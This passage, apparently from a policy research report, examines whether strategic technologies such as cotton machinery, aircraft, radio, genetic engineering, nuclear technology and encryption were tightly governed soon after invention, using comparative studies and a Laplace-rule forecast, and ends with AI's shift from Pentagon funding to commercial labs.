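By then the export ban was probably helping Britain's foreign competitors. The 25 per cent premium on smuggled English machines worked like a protective tariff for machine-makers in France and Belgium, and by 1841 some of them could undercut the smugglers. One MP recalled that after the American war, Britain had stopped selling France the copper sheathing that protected ships' hulls, and the French had built their own factories. Two centuries later, Europe's governments built Galileo, their own satellite navigation system, for much the same reason, since the United States could cut off their access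 to GPS.

### Aircraft: rules for the sky

Orville and Wilbur Wright, who paid for their experiments out of their bicycle business, made the first powered flight on 17 December 1903. The US War Department showed no interest when they offered it their machine in 1905, and signed a contract only in 1908. British officials were also slow to act. Around the end of 1912, a defence committee noted that the main practical use of aircraft so far had been naval or military, and that the government still had no power to restrict flights for national defence.

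In 1911 the British government gained the power to restrict aircraft for public safety. That year pilots flew over the crowds at the Oxford and Cambridge boat race and at an air display, and an aeroplane in Paris killed the French war minister. Parliament responded with the Aerial Navigation Act, which let a minister close areas to aircraft. A pilot who flew into a closed area risked six months in prison, a £200 fine, or both.

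The Aerial Navigation Act of 1913 was a defence measure that allowed officers to fire on an aircraft that entered a prohibited area and ignored their signals. Airminded's *Tuesday, 11 February 1913* describes it as the first legal basis for British air defence. Parliament passed the bill in six days that February, during a wave of reports of mysterious airships on the coast. Airminded's *Air-port ’13* calls the scare a tempting explanation for the act. It may account for the hurry, but officials also had more concrete reasons to act. The previous June, a German Zeppelin had flown uninvited over Dutch fortifications at a height of 300 feet. Regulations that followed in March required foreign pilots to get a permit from a British consul and give eighteen hours' notice, according to Airminded's *Wednesday, 5 March 1913*.

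Both acts came within ten years of the Wrights' flight, but they regulated where pilots could fly. A British engineer could still design an aeroplane, build it, publish the drawings and sell it abroad without permission. Aviation is therefore a case of early control only if any binding rule counts as control.

War changed this just after the ten years ended. In August 1914 the British government used its new powers to ban nearly all private flying over the country. The United States, by contrast, wanted more people to know how to make aircraft when it entered the war in 1917, because it needed thousands of them. The Wright and Curtiss companies had spent years fighting over patents, and the government pressed the industry to pool them so that every manufacturer could build warplanes.

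The first strict peacetime limits on building aircraft applied to Germany after its defeat in the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in January 1920, abolished Germany's air force and banned the country from making or importing aircraft or aircraft engines for six months. The Allies then extended the ban and followed it with limits on aircraft size and performance, which lasted until 1926. German firms moved some of their work abroad, with Junkers building aircraft near Moscow and Dornier building them in Italy.

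Other countries adopted ordinary regulation. The Paris Convention of October 1919 recognised each state's complete sovereignty over the air above its territory. It required aircraft on international flights to carry a nationality mark and a certificate of airworthiness, and their pilots to hold licences. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and Congress passed no general law on civil flying until the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Aircraft makers had lobbied for that law because they thought passengers and investors would stay away from an industry without safety standards. The Commerce Department began to inspect aircraft, license pilots and light the air routes at night. Its inspectors could keep a badly designed aeroplane out of commercial service but did not control who could design aircraft.

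The United States created a standing system of export licences for arms and aircraft in 1935. By then the aeroplane was more than thirty years old and had been used in a world war.

### Radio: licences in Britain, free entry in America

Guglielmo Marconi filed the first patent for wireless telegraphy in 1896, according to CIMSEC, a website on naval affairs. He hoped to sell a commercial service, but navies took an interest in a device that could send messages to ships at sea.

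Britain's Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 made it an offence to install or operate a radio station in the country, or on a British ship, without a licence from the Postmaster General. Anyone who wanted only to experiment was entitled to a licence, though the Postmaster General could attach conditions. The act let the government limit interference, carry out international agreements on radio and protect naval communications. It also extended an existing state power, because the Post Office had run Britain's inland telegraphs as a monopoly since 1870. The act determined who could own and use a transmitter, so it was more than a safety rule. British radio therefore fits the claim that strategic technologies are tightly governed at first, but only loosely, because experimenters could get licences on easy terms.

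America left radio alone for longer. Amateurs with home-made sets soon interfered with one another and with the Navy, and by 1902 naval officers were asking for regulation. Congress did not pass a general law until August 1912, four months after the *Titanic* sank. The Radio Act required stations and operators to have licences and moved amateurs to short wavelengths, which experts then thought almost useless. A federal appeals court confirmed in 1923 that the government had to license any American citizen or company that met the conditions, so it could regulate how they used radio but could not choose which of them used it.

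One clause went much further, letting the president close private stations or take them over "in time of war or public peril or disaster". On 7 April 1917, the day after America declared war on Germany, the Navy took control of all of them.

### The Navy's bid for a monopoly

The Navy wanted control of radio stations before the war allowed it to take them over. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes a bill that several departments drafted in 1916. It would have let the president take over stations in peacetime and allowed the Navy to buy coastal stations from owners who wished to sell. In December, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to go further and buy every commercial station within two years. He complained of interference and duplicated effort, and thought the government had to control the stations before the first hint of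 hostilities.

American Marconi, a subsidiary of British Marconi, led the opposition. Its general manager, Edward Nally, argued that the government would be both competitor and regulator. Most of the amateur associations also objected. The war began before the committee had finished with the bill, and during the war the Navy bought most of the coastal stations without waiting for Congress.

When Daniels returned in December 1918 to ask for a permanent monopoly, one congressman rebuked him for spending public money on a system that the committee had declined to authorize. The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses of Congress. On 16 January 1919 the committee voted unanimously to shelve the bill. The government, which had taken complete control of the stations during the war, returned the remaining private ones to their owners on 1 March 1920.

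Naval officers then tried another way to keep radio out of British hands. General Electric had developed the Alexanderson alternator, a transmitter powerful enough for reliable transatlantic service. British Marconi offered just over $3 million for 24 of them and wanted exclusive use. On 7 and 8 April 1919, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper met General Electric's managers and appealed to their patriotism. Bullard also told Owen Young, who led the company's side, that President Wilson wanted an American company in control. The directors called off the sale, although the company had spent over $1 million on the device and now had no customer for it.

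The officers and the company therefore planned a new American radio firm. In a draft agreement, the Navy promised to urge Congress to grant the firm a monopoly, but Daniels hesitated to sign, and General Electric went ahead without him. It bought British Marconi's stake in American Marconi, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on 17 October 1919. Under RCA's articles, every director and officer had to be a US citizen, and foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 per cent of the stock. A naval officer attended board meetings to present the government's views.

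Accounts differ on whose idea RCA was. *Regulating a New Medium* presents it as General Electric's compromise between a government monopoly and foreign control. Howeth gives Hooper much of the credit. Howeth was writing the Navy's own history, but Young, who had no need to flatter Hooper, did the same. The danger of foreign control may have been smaller than the Navy believed. *Reason* magazine quotes the view that American fears were "if not baseless, at least exaggerated", because Britain's economy was weak and Marconi had lost most of its technical lead.

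No law obliged General Electric to refuse the sale, so the founding of RCA does not count as tight governance. Still, the British owners sold partly because they thought Congress might soon ban foreign control of American stations. Thirty-one years after Marconi's patent, the Radio Act of 1927 barred foreigners from voting more than one-fifth of a licensed company's stock and created a commission that could refuse licences.

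### Genetic engineering: rules against accidents

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University joined DNA from two different viruses. The next year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put recombined DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Berg had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

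In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance or DNA from animal viruses. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match precautions to risk. The more dangerous experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would not yet attempt the most dangerous ones.

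The organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda. They worried about a careless researcher infecting a colleague or a city, and the US government also had little reason to think about the research in terms of national power, since President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union, however, signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly built up Biopreparat, a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. At least one government therefore treated the new biology as strategic, and it responded by funding its own work and keeping it secret.

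The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar proposals into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited some experiments. Scientists who took NIH money had to follow them, and other federal agencies adopted them for their own grants. A laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. Private companies did not have to follow them.

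Guidelines on recombinant DNA shaped the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In September 1978 a Harvard team had to take its experiment to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment for natural human DNA. That rule did not cover the work of Genentech, a small private company, because it had built its insulin gene from chemicals. Genentech announced success that same month.

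Some authorities did set rules that applied to everyone. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier genetic experiments in 1976 and passed an ordinance the next year that also covered companies. In 1978 Britain began requiring anyone conducting genetic experiments to notify the authorities. Congress debated several bills but passed none. These measures all concerned laboratory safety, and none tried to stop foreigners from learning the technique.

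The fears faded as evidence came in. Government scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, and the mice almost never became infected. The standard laboratory strain also survived poorly in the human gut. NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed only routine precautions. Scientists had accepted strict rules partly because they expected to loosen them once they knew more.

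### Security rules for pathogens

Rules against deliberate misuse came later and from other parts of government. In the early 1990s the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, agreed to control exports of dangerous microbes and some of the equipment for growing them. In 1995 an American with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by mail. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating laboratories that shipped such organisms, but laboratories that only kept them did not have to register.

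In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and two senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. Within weeks Congress barred several groups, including felons and most citizens of countries that the United States designated as sponsors of terrorism, from possessing listed pathogens and toxins. A 2002 law required everyone who held them to register, and the government began background checks on everyone with access. Such checks have limits. The FBI later concluded that the sender worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory, where he had authorized access to anthrax.

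These limits on ownership are binding, but they cover only a list of dangerous organisms and toxins. A biologist can still edit the genes of yeast or tomatoes without a security check.

Governments have occasionally tried to control the knowledge as well. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods, but later agreed to the publication of revised papers. The Dutch government required the Dutch researcher Ron Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal, and granted it. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for a year from January 2012, and from 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. The funding pause, like the guidelines of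 1976, did not apply to privately funded work.

### What moved governments to act

The table gives the first rules for each technology and the first lasting peacetime limits on who could develop, own, publish or export it. It leaves out the wartime measures of 1914 and 1917.

| Technology | First demonstration or patent | First binding rules | First lasting limits of the stricter kind | Years to the stricter limits |
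|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-spinning machinery | 1769 | Export ban, 1774 | The same ban | 5 |
| Radio in Britain | 1896 | Station licences, 1904 | The same licences | 8 |
| Radio in the United States | 1896 | Station and operator licences, 1912 | Selective licensing and a cap on foreign ownership, 1927 | 31 |
| Aircraft | 1903 | British flying restrictions, 1911 | Limits on German manufacture, 1920; US export licences, 1935 | 16 or 32 |
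| Genetic engineering | 1972 | Conditions on NIH grants, 1976 | Export controls on dangerous microbes, early 1990s | About 20 |

Accidents and interference led governments to regulate how people used a technology. After the Paris crash, the authorities set rules for where pilots could fly; after the *Titanic* sank, they set rules for which wavelengths amateurs could use; and after Berg's colleagues raised the possibility that bacteria could escape from the laboratory, they set rules for how biologists should handle them. Anyone who followed the rules could carry on. Fear of foreigners led governments to limit who could have a technology, as with the bans on machine exports and the cap on foreign shares in radio companies. War led to the most complete control, but most of it ended soon after the fighting, except in defeated Germany.

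Civilian origin seems to matter less than whether the state already had a policy it could extend. Parliament had been banning exports of industrial tools for decades when cotton machinery appeared, and the Post Office already ran the telegraphs when Marconi arrived. Britain imposed controls on both technologies within ten years. No department had comparable powers over aircraft or recombinant DNA, and the US government did not run the country's telegraphs. Officials had to win new powers from a legislature, while pilots, biologists and radio companies could argue about the terms.

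## Do comparative studies find a common pattern?

Studies comparing several strategic technologies find patterns, but early control is not one of them. The most detailed is Jade Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis of July 2019, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* In its three American cases, the state tried harder to stop firms from spreading a technology as it matured, so the worst disputes over control came decades after the first breakthroughs.

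### Three actors and three phases

Leung studied what she calls strategic general-purpose technologies. To qualify, a technology must have uses across many industries and offer profits that its developers can keep. It must also matter to national security, either because armies can use it or because it could do serious harm.

Three actors have a stake in such a technology. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit. Researchers, by which Leung means those in universities and non-profit institutes, want to pursue and publish their work. In her model these goals stay the same, but there are changes in who pays for research, who is best at innovating, what the law allows and how worried the public is.

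The technology passes through three phases.

1. In *emergence and promise*, scientists open up a new field. The state pays for most of the research, because private investors cannot yet tell whether it will make money.
2. In *commercialization and proliferation*, firms take over the funding and the lead in innovation. They sell around the world, other countries catch up, and officials begin to fear misuse.
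3. In *consolidation and contestation*, a few large firms dominate the market and their conflict with the state sharpens, typically after a sudden event such as an accident or a notorious misuse.

In the model, attempts at control should grow for two reasons. First, the state and the researchers initially need each other's money and ideas, but later firms want to sell abroad, and the state sees some of their customers as enemies. Second, once the industry matures, legislators can write laws about particular products that particular companies sell, which is much easier than writing one about a promising line of research.

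### What happened in the three cases

Leung tested the model on aerospace (mainly satellites and rockets), biotechnology and cryptography. She dates the start of the third phase to 1991 for cryptography and 2001 for the other two. The table summarizes her main results in words.

| What changed as the technology matured | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's dependence on firms' technology | Grew | Grew | Grew |
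| The state's efforts to stop firms spreading the technology | Grew | Grew | Grew |
| The state's efforts to stop researchers spreading knowledge | Not relevant | Grew | Grew |
| The importance of state support for research | Declined | Declined | Declined |
| Legal constraints on firms | Unchanged | Grew | Grew |
| Public anger at firms that sold to the state | Not relevant | Not relevant | Grew |

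The second row bears most directly on the early-control claim. In all three cases states tightened control later, though they would have had little left to do if they had always clamped down at the start. The rise of China prompted the change for satellites, the anthrax letters of 2001 and fear of bioterrorism did so for biotechnology, and foreign espionage and attacks on computers did so for cryptography. Control therefore seems to have depended on outside events as well as on the age of the technology.

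This evidence against early control is weaker than it looks, because the table records changes in control, not how strict it was. A state that went from strict rules to stricter ones gets the same entry as a state that started with none. American firms already needed a licence to export encryption when academics reinvented public-key methods, and Leung describes a strong rift between the government and independent researchers from the first phase.

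States that try harder to control a technology do not always succeed, and they may try hardest when they have the least chance of containing it. Leung finds that the government's conflict with cryptography firms kept growing, but that the firms appear to have won, first on exports and then on compulsory access to decrypted data. In a 2019 account of nuclear proliferation, reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Rosenthal and Stern similarly call secrecy and denial "waning assets" because other countries industrialize and information spreads.

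Some of the entries are also debatable. Leung's table marks the legal constraints on aerospace firms as unchanged because rules for aviation already existed, but her text describes Congress tightening the rules on satellite exports. The three cases are not an independent test of the model, since Leung says she built it from earlier scholarship and "general intuition" and then refined it somewhat using the same cases.

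### Where the cases departed from the model

Leung explains most of the misfits by three circumstances that the model had left out.

One difference between technologies is whether they began as defence-first or civilian-first. Aerospace and cryptography were defence-first, and the state cared about security from the beginning. Biotechnology was civilian-first, and the state initially cared about economic growth and took up security much later. An early international norm against biological weapons also discouraged military interest in biotechnology for decades.

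Another factor is whether the industry can survive without government customers. Aerospace firms mostly can't, including newer ones such as SpaceX, which at the time of the thesis was competing with Boeing and Lockheed Martin for NASA's contracts. Their dependence gave the state leverage over them that it never had over firms selling encryption or medicines.

The last concerns public criticism, which the model predicted would restrain firms from selling to the state. It did restrain well-known companies such as Apple and Google, but little-known network operators cooperated with the NSA and suffered much less for it.

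The first of these matters most here. Leung thinks it plausible that the state works harder to stop the spread of defence-first technologies, and that the law constrains firms and researchers less when a technology is civilian-first. But she says her evidence, which includes only one civilian-first case, is "insufficient at this stage" to test either idea.

### Which technologies did Leung leave out?

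Leung rated seven candidate technologies for economic value, security relevance and generality. She selected biotechnology and cryptography, which rated high on all three, and aerospace, which rated high on the first two and moderate on generality. She excluded nuclear technology because its generality was low and microprocessors because their security relevance was low. She also excluded lasers and nanotechnology.

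The nuclear rating is reasonable, since reactors and bombs have far fewer uses than computers. But excluding nuclear technology removed the strongest example of early control. It also removed a case that fits Leung's pattern badly, because Congress began to relax the nuclear controls in the 1950s, just as companies were becoming interested in reactors.

The rating for microprocessors has held up less well. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the advanced chips that firms use to train AI models, which Vermeer says is meant to maintain its advantage in AI. Intel sold its first microprocessor in 1971, so these controls came about half a century later. That would have fit Leung's pattern of growing control very well. One omission thus supports her pattern and the other weakens it, so including both might have made her result messier but not necessarily different.

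The rating also shows how hard it is to judge strategic importance, even for a specialist. In 2019 a careful scholar put microprocessors in the lowest category for security, but three years later they were at the centre of American policy towards China.

Leung also required each technology to have developed from basic research into a mature commercial industry, which may have skewed the sample. This requirement would exclude any technology that a state controlled so tightly that no such industry emerged.

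### Two policy studies

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), from Harvard's Belfer Center, compared nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. Allen and Chan chose them because they had transformed national security, and asked what the American government could learn from how it had managed each. They describe no fixed order in which control arrives. They argue that a government must both promote and restrain commercial activity, and that its interests change as the technology does.

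Allen and Chan's example of too little restraint is the Rolls-Royce Nene, a British jet engine. Britain sold some to the Soviet Union soon after the Second World War, and Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15, which fought British and American forces in Korea. Nobody doubted that jet engines were strategic, and the British government had the power to refuse the sale. Their example of changing interests is biological weapons, which the United States developed energetically but gave up once they were becoming cheap and simple enough for much weaker countries to make.

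In a 2024 study for the research institute RAND, Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four points. He chose them because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, and because they differ so much from one another.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
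| Dual-use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less and less | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Nuclear technology is the only case with a "yes" in every row, and the only one that came under tight, lasting and comprehensive state control. With four cases, that could be a coincidence, but it fits the histories, in which physicists needed plutonium while programmers needed only a computer. Vermeer concludes that governments can rarely rely on controlling knowledge or software alone, and that effective schemes focus on things inspectors can count.

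He also stresses agreement among the people concerned. Biologists kept to their 1974 moratorium because they were few and broadly agreed about the danger. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. His work breached his country's regulations, and other researchers who knew about it had not stopped him. By then the field was larger, more money was at stake, and the arguments were about ethics as well as safety.

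Vermeer cites a dilemma from the scholar David Collingridge that gives a general reason to expect controls to come late. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become expensive. For instance, if the internet's designers had foreseen censorship, they might have made it harder by building the system of website names differently.

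In an extract reprinted by AI Safety Fundamentals, the defence analyst Paul Scharre observes that states sometimes accept an international ban on a weapon they do not yet have because they are unsure how useful it would be. Uncertainty about a technology's strategic value can therefore make early control easier, whereas according to the early-control claim, states act because that value is plain. Scharre is writing about agreements between countries, though, and a government can restrict its own firms without its rivals' consent.

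Vermeer suggests that parts of the nuclear model may suit AI if it proves dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. If the risks are small, he says, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the geneticists' example and warns against repeating the fight over encryption.

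Vermeer and Leung disagree about one of the technologies they both cover. Leung rates biotechnology high for security relevance and treats it as dual-use. Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate subject, and so says genetic engineering was not dual-use. Neither is wrong, so any table that gives a technology a single label can mislead.

None of these studies was designed to test whether states always take control early, and all of them chose cases at least partly by how governments had behaved. Leung required her cases to be relevant to security, which in her words "guarantees the involvement of the state". Vermeer needed technologies whose governance was already famous. Their samples are useful for studying how control works but are poor evidence of how often it happens.

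### Ten technologies side by side

The ten technologies described above are a larger set of cases and allow a rough count. The table lists the first binding limit on who could develop, own, publish or export each one.

| Technology | First demonstration or patent | First tight control | Origin | Within ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Fission, 1938; reactor, 1942 | Military secrecy rules, 1940 | Defence-first, after a civilian discovery | Yes |
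| Public-key cryptography | 1973 in secret; 1976 in public | Export licences, already in force | Defence-first | Yes, for exports |
| Satellites | 1957 | US limits on ownership, 1962 | Defence-first | Yes |
| Computers | 1943 | Embargo on communist countries, about 1950 | Defence-first | Only if a general embargo counts |
| Transistors | 1947 | The same embargo | Civilian-first | Only if a general embargo counts |
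| Internet | 1969 | None in its first decades | Defence-funded, for researchers | No |
| Textile machinery | 1769 | British export ban, 1774 | Civilian-first | Yes, for exports |
| Aviation | 1903 | Limits on German manufacture, 1920; US export licences, 1935 | Civilian-first | No |
| Radio | 1896 | British licences, 1904; US selective licensing, 1927 | Civilian-first | Yes in Britain, no in the United States |
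| Genetic engineering | 1972 | Export controls on dangerous microbes, early 1990s | Civilian-first | No |

On this evidence, aviation alone refutes the claim that strategic technologies are always tightly controlled at first. Genetic engineering and the internet are weaker counterexamples, because few officials saw either as a matter of national power in its first ten years.

Early control holds up better as a tendency than as a universal rule. Five of the ten technologies fit if one uses the British record for radio and ignores the embargo on the communist countries. There is a good case for ignoring the embargo, since at first it covered even typewriters. But it did limit exports, so a strict reading of the definition would add computers and transistors, making seven.

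The table also gives a little more evidence on a question Leung could not settle, whether civilian-first technologies face fewer constraints. Three of the five technologies with military origins came under early control, against two of the five civilian-first ones. A difference of one case means nothing, but it grows to three of four against two of six if the internet is counted as civilian-first, which fits Vermeer's description of it as developed mainly for non-military uses. It grows again if American radio replaces British radio. All of this leans towards Leung's hunch that civilian-first technologies do face fewer constraints, but the result depends too much on how single technologies are classified to confirm it.

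### How the count changes

Shortening the window from ten years to five excludes British radio and leaves four cases. Extending it from ten years to twenty adds aviation and genetic engineering, for a total of seven. Aviation qualifies only because of the limits the Allies imposed on a defeated Germany, which is hardly what people mean by governments controlling their own strategic industries.

The choice of country can matter as much. Britain licensed radio stations 23 years before the United States began to choose who could have a licence. It also kept Colossus secret while the American army was showing ENIAC to the newspapers. Even in nuclear technology, engineers in Amsterdam and Bonn worked on centrifuges without any controls until the US government complained.

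The definition of "tight" matters most. Cotton machinery and encryption count as tightly governed only because of rules at the border. The NSA did impose secrecy orders on two inventors in 1978, but they lasted only months. If tight governance had to restrict a country's own citizens at home, only nuclear technology, satellites and British radio would pass. At the other extreme, Grogan requires control only over strategic applications, not over "the underlying physics or mathematics". All ten cases pass that test, which amounts to the eventual-authority claim.

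### From a count to a forecast

Laplace's rule is one way to turn such a count into a probability for the next technology. If s of n cases fit the pattern, the rule puts the probability that the next one will fit at (s + 1)/(n + 2). It in effect adds two imaginary cases, one that fits and one that does not, so a few real cases that all fit never produce certainty.

Leung's finding that states tried harder over time held in all three cases, so the chance that it will hold in a fourth is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 per cent. Early control occurred in five cases out of ten, so the chance of it in the next case is (5 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 50 per cent. The 80 per cent figure does not support the early-control claim, because it concerns whether control grows later.

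Each definition gives its own forecast.

| What counts as a fit | Fits out of ten | Chance for the next technology |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the technology itself within ten years | 5 | 50% |
| The same, within five years | 4 | 42% |
| The same, within twenty years | 7 | 67% |
| Within ten years, with American radio in place of British | 4 | 42% |
| Within ten years, counting the general embargo | 7 | 67% |
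| Within ten years, counting only limits on people at home | 3 | 33% |
| Authority over military uses, with no deadline | 10 | 92% |

Anyone who quotes a figure near the bottom of this table while talking about licences for AI companies has changed the subject.

The figures are also less exact than they look. Laplace's rule starts by assuming that every underlying frequency, from never to always, is equally likely. Under that assumption, if three cases out of three fit, there is still a 5 per cent chance that the true frequency is below 47 per cent. If five out of ten fit, there is a 90 per cent chance that it is between 27 and 73 per cent.

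Those ranges would be right if the ten technologies were a random sample from a complete list of strategic technologies, but nobody has such a list. People choose famous cases in hindsight. Electricity and the railways, which Ding and Dafoe count as strategic in their day, are not among the ten. If five missing technologies had escaped early control, adding them would make the count five out of fifteen and lower the forecast to 6/17, or 35 per cent. If all five had come under early control, the forecast would rise to 11/17, or 65 per cent.

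The bias can go both ways. Secrecy makes some technologies famous, like the atomic bomb, but it hides others completely. A historian listing strategic technologies in 1975 could not have included public-key cryptography, because GCHQ was keeping it secret. If academics had not come up with the same idea a year later, it might have stayed off such lists until 1997, when GCHQ's work was made public. Governments may have controlled other technologies so well that nobody outside has heard of them.

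The cases are also mostly American. Seven of the ten verdicts rest mainly on what the United States did, largely in the decades when it led the world in technology and was engaged in the Cold War. The results may not carry over to other political systems. In the Soviet Union, the state owned practically every factory and laboratory, so nearly any technology there would have counted as tightly governed from the start.

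The cases were also not independent of one another. Bell Labs borrowed the Manhattan Project's procedures to keep the transistor secret. When the NSA's director asked for controls on cryptography, Leung interpreted this as a request for the kind of law that already covered atomic data. Satellites and encryption moved on and off the same munitions list in the same decade, and a single embargo covered both computers and transistors. So the table partly shows one government's habits several times over, which makes the forecast less certain without raising or lowering it. If the ten cases carried only as much information as four independent ones, two of which fitted, the estimate would still be 50 per cent, but the 90 per cent range would widen to between 19 and 81 per cent.

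## How do AI's origins differ from military-led programmes?

The common contrast between an atomic bomb built by the US Army and AI built by companies is too simple. Fission was a civilian discovery before the Army took over the work and closed it to outsiders. The US Defense Department paid for most American research on AI for about thirty years but, unlike the Army with fission, left most of it open. By the time AI became valuable, companies owned most of what mattered.

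### A civilian idea and military money

According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the idea of AI came from the private sector. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs published influential work on chess-playing machines in 1950. In 1955 he proposed the Dartmouth Conference with an IBM researcher and two young mathematicians, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 towards it. But the Air Force paid for nearly all the work on Logic Theorist, which many regard as the first successful AI program. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote it to prove theorems in logic, and did much of the programming on a computer that the Air Force had also funded. Companies were slower to commit. IBM took part in the early research, but an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

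ARPA, the Pentagon agency now called DARPA, opened an office for computer research in 1962. For the next three decades it provided most of the country's funding for AI. It concentrated this funding on a few universities, chiefly MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. A computing project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. In 1971 the agency committed $3 million a year for five years to developing computer programs that could understand speech.

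Leung nevertheless classes AI as civilian-first in *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, because the main ideas came from universities and then company laboratories, and because the state was at first interested mainly in AI's economic value, with military uses becoming central only in 2014. The first reason is sound, but the second is hard to reconcile with what J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, argued in 1964. He said AI was central to the agency's mission because it would improve military command systems. AI's early history most resembles that of the internet, which civilian researchers also developed with defence funding.

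Congress tightened the terms of Pentagon research funding in 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to research of "direct and apparent" military use. Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) reports that the Pentagon kept its policies in line with it. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, told AI researchers to show practical results or lose their grants. Basic research fell from about 60 per cent of the DARPA computing office's budget at the start of the 1970s to 42 per cent by 1980. These conditions applied only to research the Pentagon funded, so anyone with other funding could ignore them.

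### Strategic Computing

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on the Strategic Computing programme, its most ambitious attempt at AI. DARPA planned to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together until they produced machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. Japan had announced a rival programme in 1981, which helped DARPA make its case.

Strategic Computing's projects for the armed services make the programme look more military than it was. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists a robotic vehicle for the Army, battle-management software for the Navy and a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the original plan was to advance computing in general, but people thought this would not win support in Washington,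 so DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, built the pitch to Congress around the three military systems.

About 60 per cent of the money went to companies, including AT&T, IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments. The programme had some technical successes but never produced the thinking machines it had promised. By the end of the 1980s the managers of DARPA's computing office had decided that AI was not the "next wave" they had hoped for, and cut the AI work back to projects with direct military use.

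### Why the Pentagon's money brought little secrecy

The Pentagon could have written secrecy into its AI contracts, as the Army had done with physicists, but it rarely did so for basic research, partly because it hardly supervised the work. Newell recalled that in the 1960s researchers told ARPA only in general terms what they would do with a grant, and then "did what we thought was right with it". ARPA was also trying to create a new academic field, which required students, who needed to publish.

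By the 1980s DARPA supervised the work more closely, but it had a new reason to keep it open. It wanted companies to turn the research into products the armed services could buy. It therefore held annual tests of speech-recognition systems and let groups without Pentagon contracts take part, including Cambridge University and a French laboratory. The best techniques spread quickly to all the participants, and from them into commercial products.

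Universities also defended their openness. In the early 1980s officials tried to stop scientists from presenting some unclassified work that might help the Soviet Union. In 1985 President Reagan settled the matter largely in the universities' favour. The government was to classify federally funded basic research if national security required control, and researchers could otherwise publish freely.

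AI research in these decades was probably open mainly because there was little to hide. The speech programme of 1971 aimed to recognize 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. An enemy who learned how to do this would have gained very little. The openness of this research is therefore weak evidence of how a government would treat AI that worked well enough to win battles.

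### From defence grants to gaming chips

The US government's share of computing was shrinking long before AI succeeded. Roland and Shiman report that it paid for about two-thirds of American computer research in the 1950s, a quarter by 1975 and 15 per cent by 1979. Its share of the computers in use fell from more than half in the 1950s to 5 per cent in 1975. According to Glickman's *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*, civilians were buying far more chips than the armed forces by the late 1970s. DARPA later tried and failed to find ways of making advanced chips without the enormous volumes that only civilian markets could support, so it had to rely on commercial manufacturers.

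Modern AI relied on two products of the consumer economy. Video games had created a market for graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, and people had filled the web with photographs for their own reasons. Both suited neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to identify the objects in photographs. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled images, using two graphics cards made for gamers. Each program had five guesses per picture. All five were wrong on 15.3 per cent of the pictures for the Toronto network, and on 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Hinton had moved from the United States to Canada in the 1980s, partly because he did not want Pentagon funding. Canadian public funds supported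 his research instead, so the breakthrough owed a good deal to civilian government funding.

Companies entered the field immediately. Google bought the three researchers' start-up in 2013 and the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Seven of the ten largest contributors to a leading AI conference in 2017 were still universities, but Google contributed more than any of them.

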